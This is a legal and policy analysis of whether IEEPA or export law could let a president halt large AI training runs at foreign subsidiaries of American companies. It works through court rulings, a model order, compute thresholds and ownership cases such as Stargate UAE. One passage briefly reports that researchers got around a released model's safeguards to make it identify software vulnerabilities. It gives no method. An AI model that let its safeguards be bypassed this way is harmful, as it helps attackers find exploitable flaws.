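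Chief Justice Roberts wrote the main opinion. The government had relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, that Congress is always explicit when it delegates its taxing power, and that the government could not identify any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Reading the word that way would also make IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because the act covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. No earlier president had read IEEPA to allow tariffs.

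Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to show clear authorization from Congress before it claims an extraordinary power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought that ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough.

| Position | Justices |
|---|---|
| IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, on an ordinary reading of its text | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
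| The president also needed clear authorization under the major questions doctrine, and lacked it | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| There was no need to use the doctrine | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson |
| IEEPA authorizes the tariffs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito |

Lower courts have to follow the part of the opinion that six justices joined, because only that part is the Court's holding. They do not have to follow the three-justice discussion of the major questions doctrine, although earlier decisions had already established the doctrine in other areas.

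### Testing both sides against the ruling

The holding concerns which actions IEEPA allows a president to take, so it doesn't decide whether he may apply them to foreign subsidiaries. An order that copied the Iran rule would prohibit dealings. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in the statute, and the majority gave prohibiting transactions as an ordinary example of what IEEPA allows.

Past practice also helps the government more here than it did in the tariff case. The majority treated the absence of any earlier IEEPA tariff as strong evidence that the power did not exist. For rules that bind subsidiaries, the government can cite at least one precedent, the 1979 freeze, which bound them without any instruction from Congress.

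The ruling weakens the simplest form of the government's argument, that Congress copied TWEA's phrase and therefore adopted the Treasury's reading of it. In the tariff case, the government relied on *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975), in which a specialized appeals court upheld President Nixon's import surcharge under TWEA, two years before Congress copied the relevant words into IEEPA. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress adopts an existing judicial interpretation only when the meaning is "well-settled", and one limited decision from an intermediate court doesn't settle a meaning.

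Congress had even less judicial precedent to adopt on subsidiaries, because in 1977 the broad reading existed mainly in the Treasury's own regulations. The government could argue that those regulations were long-standing and that the House committee described one of them in its report, but the majority was skeptical of similar evidence about tariffs. It pointed out that in the same report the committee had criticized presidents for turning TWEA into something quite different from what Congress intended in 1917.

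The argument from section 301 avoids most of this difficulty. It doesn't depend on Congress having silently adopted someone else's interpretation, because Congress itself used the phrase in the same law to cover subsidiaries' exports. A judge who cares mainly about text can accept it, though one who would not look at a committee report might need more convincing, since the report is what makes section 301's purpose so plain.

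Justice Jackson, by contrast, would consult the committee reports. In her separate opinion, she used the House and Senate reports on IEEPA and TWEA to conclude that Congress had not meant to authorize tariffs. The reports would probably lead her toward the opposite conclusion on subsidiaries, that Congress did mean to let the president bind them.

Opponents can cite one sentence from the majority opinion, in which the Supreme Court described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The Irish subsidiary doesn't fit comfortably into either group, because it is not the target of the sanctions and is not domestic in the usual sense. But the justices were explaining why the verbs do not include taxation, and they said they were not trying to define the full limits of the president's power over imports. It would be a mistake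 to read their summary as a considered rule about foreign companies.

### Would an AI order raise a major question?

An order that halted AI training at American companies' foreign subsidiaries would likely be challenged under the major questions doctrine. It could leave data centers worth billions of dollars idle. It would also be new, because earlier IEEPA rules for subsidiaries dealt with Iranian or North Korean customers, boycotts, or foreign government property.

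Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to exempt emergency statutes or foreign affairs from the doctrine. But their reasoning on foreign affairs relied heavily on the case being about tariffs, which the Constitution lets only Congress impose in peacetime. They left open how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A ban on dealing with a foreign adversary is closer to the president's traditional role than a tax is, but a ban on a company's own computing work that involves no foreign adversary is further from it.

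The dissenters would probably be more receptive to the government. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply in the same way to foreign affairs, and that a power to prohibit imports should include the lesser power to tax them. The majority rejected that second argument, but a president who ordered a ban would not need it, because both sides agreed that the statute includes the power to prohibit. Thomas wrote separately that Congress may hand over most of its powers to the president without limit.

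So if the dissenters took the same approach to subsidiaries, the government would need two more votes. It might get them from Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who have usually read broad grants of power broadly. Gorsuch's concurring opinion accuses them of reading IEEPA more narrowly than they had read other emergency and regulatory statutes. This vote count is only a rough guide because the case was about a different question, and a justice who accepted the ownership test might still object to using it against AI training.

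### Making the parent pay

Section 218 makes the parent liable only for dealings with Iran, so a president acting alone would have to rely on IEEPA's general penalty provision. It covers people who violate an order and, since 2007, people who try or conspire to violate one or who cause a violation. A Delaware parent that told its Irish subsidiary to ignore the order would be liable, but a parent that knew nothing about the violation probably would not be.

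A president could get much the same result by imposing duties on the US parent itself, as President Biden did for investments in China. An order could require the parent to withdraw its money, software and staff from a forbidden project, and to report what its subsidiaries were doing. These duties would be much less vulnerable to legal challenge, because a Delaware company is clearly subject to US jurisdiction. They would probably remain in force even if a court struck down the ban on the subsidiary.

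### How strong is each side?

The government has the better argument about what the phrase means. Section 301 uses the same words to cover foreign subsidiaries, the Senate committee expected presidents to be able to control subsidiaries' exports in emergencies, and President Carter bound subsidiaries under IEEPA within two years of its enactment. The later statutes are weaker evidence against the government's reading than they first appear.

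Opponents have the stronger arguments on nearly everything apart from the phrase itself. Judges no longer defer to OFAC, and no court has endorsed OFAC's definition under IEEPA. Presidents since 1979 have mostly used the power narrowly, and six justices have just refused to read IEEPA as broadly as its words might allow. International law gives a cautious judge another reason not to apply the statute to foreign companies.

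A court seems somewhat more likely than not to let a president use IEEPA to stop a majority-owned foreign subsidiary from dealing with a named foreign adversary. The odds are lower if the order relies on a minority stake and a vaguer idea of control. They are probably lower still if it forbids the subsidiary's own work rather than its dealings with an adversary, because neither the 1977 reports nor the 1979 freeze covers a ban like that.

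## Could an IEEPA order treat AI training as a forbidden transaction?

The Cuba and Iran rules forbid dealings with a named country, but an order to halt AI training would forbid a kind of work. If the Delaware software company's Irish subsidiary trains a model in Finland for its own use, with Irish engineers and a Finnish company's machines, there may be no sanctioned party involved. Even if a president can bind the subsidiary, IEEPA also has to allow a ban on the training itself.

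IEEPA requires a threat from abroad, property in which a foreigner has an interest, and a type of dealing that the statute lists, but it does not strictly require an enemy. Presidents have declared emergencies over problems not tied to a single country. In 1994 President Clinton declared one over the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and later presidents kept renewing it.

A related export rule comes closer to a training halt because it restricts what people do as well as what they ship. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, US persons need a license before "supporting" the development or production of such weapons, and support includes any service they know may help. But the rule is about helping with weapons programs, and no IEEPA order seems to have stopped a company from doing its own, otherwise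 lawful work where no sanctioned party was involved.

### Does the threat come from abroad?

A president may use IEEPA only to deal with a threat whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". Some of the reasons officials might worry about AI training abroad fit this test much better than others.

Theft is the danger that best fits IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat. A hostile intelligence service might find it easier to steal a model from a data center in the Persian Gulf than from one in Texas, or a host government might seize the machines holding it. Both dangers are plainly foreign. The argument is weaker for Finland, a NATO member, so a president who wanted a worldwide ban would have to explain why every foreign site was riskier than an American one.

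The danger of the model itself is harder to fit within the statute. Suppose officials fear that a new model will help people build weapons, or that its developer will lose control of it. If the developer designs the model in California and trains it in Finland, part of the danger arises abroad, and the statute requires only that a substantial part do so. But if the president lets the same company do the same training in Texas, the foreign location seems to have little to do with the danger.

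An IEEPA order must "deal with" the threat it is meant to address. Competition from China is a foreign problem, but halting the work of American-owned subsidiaries would not reduce it. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled against President Trump's drug-smuggling tariffs because they put pressure on other governments without dealing with the smuggling itself. The Supreme Court later struck down the tariffs for a different reason and left open whether such pressure counts as dealing with a threat.

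The most obvious reason to ban offshore training is probably to prevent evasion. If Congress limited training at home, companies might move it abroad, and an order could stop them. But the threat would then come from American companies avoiding American law, which is not the kind of threat Congress had in mind when it required a foreign source.

Judges have rarely second-guessed a president's finding that an emergency exists, so an order that cited the risk of theft and seizure would probably survive on this point. But under such an order, a subsidiary that could show its data center was as secure as any in the United States would have a strong case for a license, even if officials were actually worried about what the model could do.

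### Whose property, and what counts as use?

The property must be something in which a foreign country "or a national thereof has any interest". A company organized under Irish law is normally an Irish national, so the Irish subsidiary's own servers and its contracts for rented computing time should qualify. The Finnish landlord and the electricity supplier have interests of their own. Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to lift a freeze on the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. The charity held legal title to the assets, but the court ruled that the interest of foreign beneficiaries was enough.

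An opponent could object that the government was treating the Irish company as foreign to establish a foreign interest and as American to bind it. The Cuba and Iran rules don't have this problem, because they bind the American-owned company and the foreign interest belongs to a Cuban or Iranian party. IEEPA's wording does not forbid using one company for both purposes, but a judge might think it too convenient. The government could partly avoid the objection by relying on the landlord's interest in the building instead.

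The acts listed in IEEPA fit AI training more easily. They include the "use" of property, and a training run uses chips, buildings and power. They also include exercising a right with respect to property, as a subsidiary does when it draws on computing time it has already paid for. Because IEEPA lets a president "direct and compel" as well as prohibit, an order could also require a company to act, for example by keeping a half-trained model in secure storage.

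An order that covers use has some precedent. President Trump's Executive Order 13873 of 2019 lets the government prohibit the use of information technology, but only technology from companies tied to a foreign adversary. Without that limit, a ban on use would cover far too much. An American-owned bakery in Paris, for example, uses property in which a French company has an interest. If training is a "use" that a president can forbid, the only limits on the president's power over everything else that American-owned subsidiaries do abroad are the declared emergency and how courts apply the major questions doctrine after the tariff ruling.

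### Model weights and the TikTok rulings

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs, and the exemption applies whatever the format. A trained model is a file of billions of numbers called weights. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that it is uncertain whether such a file counts as informational material.

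Courts applied the exemption to a large technology company in 2020. That August, President Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department then issued a list of banned transactions, which barred American app stores from offering TikTok and, from November, barred American companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic.

On September 27, hours before the app-store ban was to begin, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked it. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. Judge Nichols thought the ban would at least indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos and other exempt material with people abroad. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by three TikTok creators, and blocked the hosting restrictions as well. Judge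 Nichols also blocked those in December. These were preliminary rulings, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before any appeals court decided the question.

The word "indirectly" makes the rulings a problem for a training ban. If weights are informational materials, a developer could argue that stopping the Irish subsidiary's run indirectly stops the subsidiary from exporting the resulting model to California. However, the TikTok restrictions would have closed a channel people were already using to send finished videos across borders, while a training ban would stop a company from making a model that does not yet exist.

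OFAC has long drawn this distinction. Under its Iran regulations, the exemption does not cover material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted that reading and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied Iran with software he adapted for each customer. A half-trained model seems even less finished than that software. However, the court partly deferred to OFAC's reading, which judges no longer have to do.

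The exemption also doesn't cover exports that the government controls for certain national security reasons, so an enforced export control on weights would remove much of the difficulty. The Commerce Department issued one in January 2025, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The safest order would forbid only the computation and leave finished weights, datasets and research papers alone.

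The First Amendment protects speech even where IEEPA would allow a restriction. Courts have treated computer source code as expression, and in the 1990s some of them struck down export rules on publishing encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI's memo suggests that model weights may have less protection, because they are instructions to a computer that people cannot read. A ban on large computations is also further from censorship than a ban on publishing, because it would apply regardless of the model's output.

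The Irish company would find a free-speech claim especially hard to make. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are affiliated with American ones. The Delaware parent could still sue over its own speech, arguing, for instance, that the order prevented it from producing a model it meant to use to express something.

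### Is offshore training easier to reach than training at home?

In some respects, an IEEPA order could reach AI training abroad more easily than training in the United States. IEEPA does not cover purely domestic transactions, so it should not apply to a training run in Texas by an American company using its own machines, American staff and American money. A training run abroad nearly always involves foreign property. A foreign subsidiary is also in a weaker constitutional position than an American company.

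The advantage is limited, because few large runs in Texas are purely domestic either. A Canadian pension fund may own part of the data center, or a Japanese bank may have lent the money for the chips. The Global Relief case shows that IEEPA can apply to an organization in Illinois if a foreigner has an interest in its property. A court would probably object if a president used a small foreign stake to halt an American company's work in Texas, since Congress deliberately took away the domestic power. But the statute does not specify how large the stake must be.

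A training run abroad is easier to bring within the words about property than a run in the United States, but harder to bring within the words about people. A Texas company is clearly subject to US jurisdiction, while the Irish company's status depends on the disputed reading of the 1977 law.

The Iran rule bars subsidiaries only from doing what US persons may not do, so an order that copied it would first need a rule for US persons. There are two realistic choices for that rule.

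One option is to ban large training runs everywhere. IEEPA does not comfortably allow that for US persons at home. The Institute for Law & AI's memo considers whether the Defense Production Act could fill part of the gap, for example by ordering companies to put other work ahead of dangerous models. It describes this use of the act as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

The order could instead ban US persons from carrying out or supporting large training runs on machines outside the United States. This would cover the Delaware company's Dublin branch and engineers in California who operate Finnish machines remotely. The subsidiary clause could then apply the same ban to the Irish company.

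That version is the most likely to survive in court, but a developer could comply by moving the training run to Texas. It would serve a president who wanted AI construction to return to the United States, as President Trump said on November 20 that he did, but it would not reduce the number of dangerous models. That would also require a domestic limit, which probably means an act of Congress.

### A model order

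An order of this kind might contain eight clauses:

1. **Emergency.** The president finds that foreign governments' efforts to steal or seize advanced AI models trained outside the United States are an unusual and extraordinary threat.
2. **Covered training.** The order applies to any training run on machines outside the United States that will bring a model's total computation above 10^25 operations.
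3. **US persons.** No US person may carry out, finance, supply or approve covered training without a license.
4. **Foreign companies.** No foreign entity that a US citizen, permanent resident or US company owns or controls may knowingly do what clause 3 forbids a US person to do.
5. **Parents.** A US parent must withdraw its money, software and staff from covered training at such an entity and report the run to the government.
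6. **Safe shutdown.** A general license allows 72 hours of work to save and secure a half-trained model and return the machines to other uses.
7. **Other licenses.** The government may license a run that meets its security and safety conditions.
8. **Penalties and exclusions.** IEEPA's penalties apply. The order does not restrict published research, the transfer of finished weights or the ordinary use of existing models.

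Clause 4 uses the Iran rule's test of control but leaves out people who are only visiting the United States, so the French consultant in New York would not count. It also keeps the knowledge requirement, which matters most to cloud providers because they often can't see what their customers are computing. But a provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, and for a run of this size that would usually be reason enough to ask what the customer is doing.

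Clause 5 is the fallback in case a court strikes down clause 4.

Clause 6 also serves a security purpose. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a company that had to stop at once might leave those copies unguarded on rented machines, making theft more likely. The order could require the company to move the copies to secure storage and keep them there.

Clause 7 would contain most of the policy. The Institute for Law & AI's memo describes a partial licensing regime under IEEPA in which companies would have to pass safety evaluations before completing a transaction. Its examples concern sales, such as an American developer selling subscriptions abroad, and applying this approach to training would extend it beyond those examples. The memo ranks IEEPA among the more promising existing powers over AI, but concludes that no combination of them could produce a complete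 system for tracking and licensing advanced models.

### Where the threshold would fall

The outbound investment rules use a threshold of 10^25 operations for most banned Chinese models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, chose the same figure in June 2026 for a proposed law on AI safety. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal would also use a financial test to exclude smaller developers.

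Suppose the Irish subsidiary rents 16,000 chips in Finland, and each chip sustains 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second after allowing for time lost to communication and faults. Together they would perform 2.56 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 2.2 × 10^24 a day. The run would reach 10^25 operations after about four and a half days.

That is very little time to notice a run and order a halt, so the ban has to depend on what the company plans as well as what it has already done. Under clause 2, the Irish company would break the rule on the first day if it knew the finished run would exceed the limit.

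The order must also define which operations count toward the limit. The subsidiary might use 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10^24 to improve it through trial and error. Neither stage reaches the limit, but together they use 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Clause 2 therefore counts all the operations that went into the model, so that a company can't avoid the limit by calling each stage a separate run.

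Splitting a training run between countries raises a harder problem. A developer might do 2.1 × 10^25 operations in Texas and 0.9 × 10^25 in Finland. Clause 2 covers this run because the model's total passes the limit and some of the computation happens abroad. The developer would argue that the order was indirectly regulating domestic computation. The government could reply that it was forbidding only the Finnish part. An order that counted only foreign operations would be easier to defend, but it would allow this run.

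The maximum fine looks small relative to the activity. If the chips cost $2.50 an hour each, renting them for four and a half days would cost about $4.3 million, and IEEPA's maximum penalty of twice the transaction's value would be about $8.7 million. Charging each day as a separate violation would not raise the total, because each day's rental is large enough that the maximum for that day would still be twice its value. A company that expected to earn hundreds of millions from the model might accept the fine as an expense. Officials could try to base the fine on the model's value instead of the rental, but that would invite a lawsuit. The threat of prison for managers who willfully defied the order would probably matter more, at least to those who might travel to the United States.

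### Orders on foreign cloud customers

Presidents have already used IEEPA to regulate AI training, though only lightly. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers had been renting American servers to disguise where their attacks came from. The order relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

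President Biden extended this use of IEEPA to AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report when a foreign customer rented computing power to train a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks, and set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. The rules that the department proposed on January 29, 2024 would also have required providers to make sure that foreign resellers of their services checked customers in the same way. According to the Institute for Law & AI's memo, this use of IEEPA caused much less controversy than the order's use of the Defense Production Act to obtain reports from American developers.

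The department had not finalized the rules when President Biden left office. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the requirement to report foreign customers' training runs. He left in place his own Executive Order 13984, the legal basis for the requirement to identify those customers.

These orders are weak precedents for halting training. Every reportable transaction had a foreign customer and an American provider, so the foreign interest was obvious, and the provider's main duty was to report it. The orders also defined a US provider as a US person, which excludes subsidiaries incorporated abroad. But they show that the government has treated a training run, measured in operations, as something IEEPA lets it regulate.

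### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

The most forceful federal action against particular AI models did not use IEEPA. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

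On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export or transfer of the models, including access by any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set temporary controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The department often sends chip companies similar letters about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes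 the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Mayer Brown thought parts of the legal basis were doubtful. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the letter went beyond the department's authority.

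The dispute ended in negotiation. On June 26 the department allowed some trusted organizations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos again. It lifted all controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though its tests had shown that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

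The letter did not regulate training, so Anthropic could have kept training new models throughout the 18 days, although the ban on foreign staff's access may have slowed some of its research. Still, the letter shows how quickly an order can work when it goes to one American company that controls the product. Anthropic shut off its models the same day, whereas the Iran penalties came years after the sales.

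Export law might also reach training abroad without a declared emergency. American chips generally remain under US export rules after they leave the country, and those rules treat a change in how a chip is used within the same foreign country as a kind of transfer. The Commerce Department could try to require a license before a Finnish data center switched its American chips from ordinary cloud work to a large training run. This requirement would apply regardless of who owned the data center. It would work less well against a center that had always used its chips for training, because there would be no change to license.

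### Would the proposed blocking powers cover sites abroad?

The clearest recent call for a power to halt training came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he had included training, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should be able to block commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and supports the passage, which does not mention where the training takes place.

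Amodei was outlining principles for legislation, so the silence is not surprising. A law that applied to American developers would not necessarily cover the Irish subsidiary. Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

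Congress could extend such a power to the Irish subsidiary by adding one sentence about foreign companies that American developers control, as it did for job discrimination in 1991. Nobody would then need to argue about what Congress meant by "jurisdiction" in IEEPA, or whether a server in Finland is part of a foreign emergency.

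## Which AI training sites abroad would an ownership test reach?

An ownership test would reach nearly every AI site that American cloud companies own abroad, but few of the sites that Gulf states are building for them. A training site usually involves several companies. One may own the building and another the chips, while a customer owns the model and decides when to train it. The Iran rule's test (half the equity, a majority of the board, or control by other means) applies to companies rather than buildings, so it can cover some companies at a site and not others.

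Suppose a president issues an order that bars US persons, and the foreign companies they own or control, from carrying out or supporting large training runs abroad.

### Who signs the contract?

American cloud providers mostly sell abroad through foreign subsidiaries. Under the Amazon Web Services (AWS) customer agreement, customers in most of Europe, the Middle East and Africa contract with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, a Luxembourg company. Microsoft's customers there generally contract with Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. Under Google Cloud's terms, customers in most of the region contract with Google Cloud EMEA Limited, also an Irish company, and those in a few countries, such as France, contract with local companies.

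Under OpenAI's business terms, customers in the European Union contract with OpenAI Ireland Limited, while most customers elsewhere contract with OpenAI OpCo, a Delaware company.

A German firm that rents chips from AWS therefore has no contract with a US person. The Luxembourg company may not own the chips either, because a sister company often holds the data center. This arrangement makes no difference under an ownership test, because Amazon owns all of these companies. It could matter a good deal under an ordinary ban, because the company that signs the contract and the company that owns the chips would both be foreign.

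### American developers and their own subsidiaries

Suppose the Delaware software company's Irish subsidiary trains a model on machines owned by an American provider's Finnish subsidiary, in a Finnish landlord's building. The order binds both subsidiaries and both parents. It doesn't bind the landlord, but the landlord can't train anything without the chips.

The nearest real example is probably Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It is based in London, where Alphabet owns a British company, DeepMind Technologies, and many of its researchers there are not American. If those researchers started a training run in Hamina, Finland, where a Google subsidiary has a large data center, a ban that binds only US persons might miss both them and the subsidiary. It would still cover any engineers in California who helped and any American who approved the budget.

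Most other American developers are less exposed to this gap. Their foreign offices employ salespeople and researchers, but decisions to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run generally come from the United States.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati technology group G42 is building it for OpenAI, with partners including Oracle, Cisco and Nvidia, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*. When the companies announced it in May 2025, they named OpenAI and Oracle as its operators.

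G42 appears to own the chips as well as the buildings. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that in November 2025 the US government cleared G42 itself to buy 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class chips, and that G42's chief executive expected the first deliveries to power Stargate's first 200 megawatts. It also describes G42's American shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took one board seat, and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

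Those investments fall well short of the Iran rule's test. Fortune (2024) identified Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, G42's chairman and the UAE's national security adviser, as the company's controlling shareholder. Microsoft can influence G42 through its board seat and the conditions of its investment, but it does not appoint most of the directors or run the company.

An order would still stop OpenAI from training there, because OpenAI and Oracle are US persons. It would leave G42 with the buildings and the chips. The ownership test would not forbid G42 from using the chips for its own model or renting them to a developer from a third country. At 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, 35,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in about two days.

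The result would be different for the rest of the campus. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025), citing the news site Semafor, reported that AWS, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI were negotiating to become tenants in September 2025, and that Google was furthest along. An earlier plan, which Fortune (2025) described while it was still under negotiation, would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. If the chips follow that split, an ownership test would cover most of the computing power in the country but not its best-known site.

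The number of sites may also grow. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the government now plans a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish how the new plan would affect the schedule. If the sites have different owners, officials would have to apply the test to each one.

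### Joint ventures in Saudi Arabia

Humain is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with the American companies AMD and Cisco to build up to a gigawatt of data centers by 2030. The same month it announced a 500-megawatt site with xAI.

A joint venture is harder to classify than G42, because a small change in the shares can change the result. If an American company and Humain each hold 50%, the Iran rule's test covers the venture. If the American company holds only 49%, the test covers the venture only if that company has a board majority or controls the business some other way.

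The test is even harder to apply to a venture with two American partners. Suppose Humain holds 40%, one American company 35% and another 25%. Americans own 60%, but neither company owns half, and the Iran rule probably does not add their stakes together. The two companies might still control the venture jointly if they had agreed to vote as a bloc, and OFAC would look for such an agreement.

New investors could dilute the stakes of all existing owners. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors in September 2026 and planned more than six gigawatts of capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data center projects move ahead despite war risks* (2026). A venture that an American company half-owns on the day of an order may be only 40% American-owned a year later, even if no one tried to avoid the test.

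The venture's tenant is usually easier to bind than the venture itself. If xAI trains its own model at a Saudi site, xAI is a US person that owns the model and directs the training, so an order that did not cover the venture would still stop that run.

### Europe's sovereign clouds

European governments and companies have worried for years that the US government could order American cloud providers to hand over data or cut off service. Providers have responded with "sovereign" clouds, which aim to keep European customers' systems under European control. There are two kinds of sovereign cloud, and an ownership test would reach only one of them.

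AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German companies run it, with staff who live in the European Union and have access to a copy of the source code. AWS says it could keep operating even if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. But Amazon owns those companies, so the ownership test covers them as plainly as it covers the Luxembourg one.

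S3NS is a French company that runs Google's cloud software in France. Thales, a defense and technology group, owns the majority of it, and Google holds a minority stake. In December 2025 S3NS gained SecNumCloud status, a French government security qualification that limits any single non-EU shareholder to 24% and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%.

These limits keep Google far below half the equity of S3NS, and Thales controls the board. The only real argument for covering S3NS is that Google controls it in some other way, through the software. That argument seems weak, because a supplier can be indispensable without choosing its customer's policies or staff. The order could still forbid Google to supply updates for a covered run, but S3NS would keep the machines and a working version of the software.

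Neither cloud is a likely place for a frontier training run. European customers mostly want them for government records, hospitals and banking. But they show how far a company can separate its foreign operations from American managers, and that only selling the shares takes those operations outside the test.

### A foreign developer on American machines

A French developer that no American owns could rent chips from AWS in Frankfurt. The order does not bind the developer, which owns the model and decides to train it, but it bars the AWS companies from supplying computing power for the run.

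Stopping the supply would interrupt the training run, but the developer could continue it elsewhere. If the half-trained model had 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a saved copy with the data needed to resume training would take up about 12 bytes per parameter, or 6 terabytes. The developer could move that copy in about 80 minutes at ten gigabits a second.

A developer might move to Nebius, a Dutch cloud company with a data center at Mäntsälä in Finland, or to a site of its own. Moving would take time, because large clusters are often full and software tuned for one doesn't always run well on another. If the developer already had a contract at the second site, the delay might be a few weeks.

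### The cases compared

| Arrangement | Building | Chips | Model | Who orders the run | Whom the order binds | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer's wholly owned subsidiary | Provider or local landlord | Usually a cloud provider | Usually the US parent | The subsidiary or its parent | Both of them, and any American-owned provider | The landlord |
| US provider's foreign cloud region, with an American customer | Provider's subsidiary or local landlord | Provider's subsidiary | The customer | The customer | The customer, the provider and its subsidiary | The landlord |
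| Stargate UAE | G42 | Apparently G42 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and Oracle | G42, with the buildings and chips |
| Saudi joint venture with an American tenant | The venture | Usually the venture | The tenant | The tenant | The tenant, and the venture if one American partner holds half or controls it | Humain, and often the venture |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's companies or a landlord | Amazon's companies | The customer | The customer | Amazon and its German companies | Customers that no American owns |
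| S3NS | S3NS or a landlord | S3NS | The customer | The customer | Google, as supplier | S3NS and its European customers |
| French developer renting from AWS | AWS subsidiary or landlord | AWS subsidiary | The developer | The developer | AWS and its subsidiaries | The developer, with its half-trained model |

### How much does the subsidiary clause add?

An ownership test would add fairly little for American developers at present. A ban that bound only US persons would already stop OpenAI at Stargate and xAI in Saudi Arabia. It would also cover any run that engineers start from California, wherever the machines are, and stop an American parent from approving or paying for its subsidiary's run. To avoid the ban, a developer would need a foreign company with its own engineers, its own money, a copy of the code and the freedom to make decisions without headquarters. Few developers would want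 to give an overseas office that much independence.

AI developers might start to want to train through foreign subsidiaries once a ban was in force, just as some trade with Iran continued through foreign subsidiaries until 2012. The subsidiary clause would be most useful for discouraging this.

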